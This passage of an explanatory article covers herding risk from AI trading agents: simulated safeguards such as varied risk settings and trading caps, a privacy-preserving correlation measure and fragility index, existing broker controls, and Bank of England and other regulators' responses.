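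Varying the risk-rule settings gives clients different volatility targets and loss limits, and their agents measure risk over different lengths of price history. Each client keeps some protection, but fewer agents sell on the same day. This safeguard accounts for most of the 63% reduction achieved by all three together. The total would have been about 76% if each safeguard had removed its usual share of whatever the others left, so their effects partly overlap.

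The cap takes effect when agents' trading passes 20% of normal daily volume, and then limits it to 10%. It restricted trading on 14.6% of days when used alone, and on 0.7% when combined with the other two measures.

The best safeguard depends on the rule that causes the selling. When every agent cut its holdings in volatile markets, varying the settings reduced the worst falls by 65%, while spreading out the trades reduced them by 19%. When every agent sold after losses, spreading out the trades reduced the worst falls by 34%, and varying the settings had no clear effect.

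Kohli explains that slower trading doesn't change the market volatility that all agents measure. Rules based on losses already take effect at different times because clients hold different portfolios, but each triggers a large sale, which does less harm when spread over several days.

The combined measures reduced the worst falls by 59–70% under 14 alternative assumptions. In the replay of the 2020 crash, with agents managing 10% of the market, they cut the extra fall from 8.6 percentage points to 2.5. The 2.5-point figure has a margin of error of 2.6 points.

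All of this comes from one independent researcher's model, and there isn't yet enough data on real agents' trading to check it. The ranking of the measures seems more reliable than the exact percentages.

Customers may also resist slower selling. Kohli compares markets in which every agent spreads out its trades with markets in which none does. A customer whose agent sells at once while the others wait would probably get a better price. A measure that helps everyone when all agents follow it may therefore still need a rule to enforce it.

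### Measuring correlation without seeing customers' trades

A regulator would need data from many brokers to know how similarly agents trade. Brokers can't freely share their customers' trades, but Kohli shows that a daily total is enough.

Each platform first rescales every agent's daily net purchases so that they average zero and have a variance of 1. It then adds them up. If S is the total for N agents and ρ is the average correlation between pairs, the average value of S² is:

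N + N(N−1)ρ

Dividing N² by the average of S² gives the effective number of independent agents. If 1,000 agents trade independently, their purchases and sales mostly cancel, so S² averages 1,000 and the effective number is 1,000. If all 1,000 trade identically, S² averages a million and the effective number is 1.

The platforms can combine their totals using a cryptographic method that reveals only the overall sum. Adding random noise then makes it very hard to tell whether any particular client's trades are in the data. In Kohli's tests with 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise produced a median error of 0.2%.

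The need for a long data record is a bigger limitation than privacy. The estimate's standard error is roughly √(2/T), where T is the number of trading days. That is about 4% after five years of data and 18% after 60 days, so a recent change in behaviour would be hard to detect.

The measure could also miss agents that act alike only in a crisis. For example, Wang and Saxena's Luna agents ignored price changes but usually sold on the false headline, so data from quiet days would not show their shared reaction. The totals would also leave out people who ask a chatbot for advice and place the order themselves.

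Correlation between agents' trades is a poor warning sign by itself, because highly correlated agents do little damage if they trade small amounts. Kohli tried to predict the worst falls in 80 simulated markets, using measures calibrated on 160 others. Correlation explained only about 1% of the variation in those falls, and provider concentration explained none.

A fragility index that also reflects the size of the agents' trades explained 56%. It is:

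Yσ√q / (1−κ)

Here q is the typical size of agents' combined daily trading relative to market volume, σ is market volatility, and Y measures how strongly trades move prices. The feedback term κ plays the same role as k in the crash formula. Leaving out κ made no difference in these tests because feedback was usually weak. The tests also favored the index, because the simulated markets mostly followed the square-root price rule it uses.

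### Rules that already apply

Some of these controls are already mandatory. According to Wang and Saxena, the US SEC requires brokers with direct market access to block orders above preset credit or capital limits. European Union rules require firms that trade by algorithm to check orders before sending them and to have a kill function that can cancel all unexecuted orders.

These rules limit what one firm or account can do. They may not prevent a crash caused by many small accounts, because a customer selling $30,000 of a stock she owns is unlikely to exceed any limit. Exchange pauses apply to everyone's combined trading, but they begin only after prices have moved.

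Wang and Saxena argue that AI trading designs fall below the standard for older algorithms. None of the 15 academic designs they reviewed describes a halt that works without the model, and none of the seven with public code enforces a loss or position limit outside the model. But none of that code can place an order with a broker, and anyone who connected it to a real account would also be subject to the broker's own controls. These gaps therefore don't show that commercial agents trade without limits.

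### What authorities are considering

The Bank of England has become more open to new rules as agents have improved. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep* reported that in 2024 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that AI trading could amplify shocks and that heads of trading would be held responsible. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that point, according to Commons' *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

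By April 2026 the Bank was simulating AI risks. In a letter to the same committee, deputy governor Sarah Breeden rejected the charge that the Bank was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. The simulations would focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

In a June speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that agents responding alike to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis. The Bank of England is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to find out which features of agents' design cause herding.

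Breeden raised three questions for this research: whether markets that use AI agents are resilient enough, whether agents' goals could include public policy objectives, and whether authorities need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading across the market. She said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that people could not realistically approve every action. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, described this as a potential shift, since the Bank had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient.

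Hall returned to the subject on November 11 in a speech titled "Principals and Agents" (Bank of England, *Speeches*). He said that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). Later that month, the Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information, as Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported.

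These speeches and assessments don't impose new requirements on firms, and neither does the House Democrats' June letter to the SEC about herding by AI agents, which Wang and Saxena describe.

Economists have suggested larger changes. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole conference, Brunnermeier (2026) argues that people may be unable to understand or predict AI agents that understand them well. The paper recommends dividing markets to preserve a human fallback and simplifying central banks' own rules. Dividing markets could keep some trading going if agents failed together, but it might also leave fewer buyers in each part.

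### The case against new rules

One argument for waiting to write rules is that the danger still appears small. Breeden said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, and the available figures show little money in customers' agentic accounts. The crashes described here happened in simulations, and real professional traders might step in to buy when agents sell too much. Rules written now could also fit the agents of 2026 better than the agents that eventually manage large sums.

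Existing supervision may also be enough for some uses. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*, published in April 2025, argued that firms' own risk management and the supervision of individual firms could help control AI in banks' and insurers' main financial decisions. This argument is weaker for trading by thousands of separate customers, since each account can be well managed while the accounts' combined sales cause a crash.

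New restrictions could also prevent useful trades. Agents with accurate information made prices more accurate in the experiments by Ross and colleagues, and Wang and Saxena's Gemini agents sometimes bought when prices fell. A halt that applies only to AI agents would block those purchases while letting everyone else keep selling.

The most serious objection is that a standard safeguard can become a new rule that all agents follow. Portfolio insurance, like stop-loss orders, was meant to protect investors. If a regulator or a large broker told every agent to sell after a 10% loss, it would create the same kind of shared trigger that caused simulated prices to collapse.

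A common halt is less dangerous than a common selling rule, because agents that stop trading can't add to the sales. But traders who know the trigger may rush to sell before it takes effect. Investors who can't sell one stock may sell another to raise cash, and many agents may place their delayed orders when the halt ends. Wang and Saxena's market has only one stock, so it can't show whether a halt would move the selling elsewhere.

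Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring a result instead of a particular setting. For example, they could require brokers to show in a stress test that their agents' combined sales would stay below a set share of market volume, while letting each broker choose its own limits. Kohli similarly recommends that supervisors consider how much the settings vary across clients. Brokers might still copy one another's settings or buy the same risk software, so supervisors would need to check that the limits differ.
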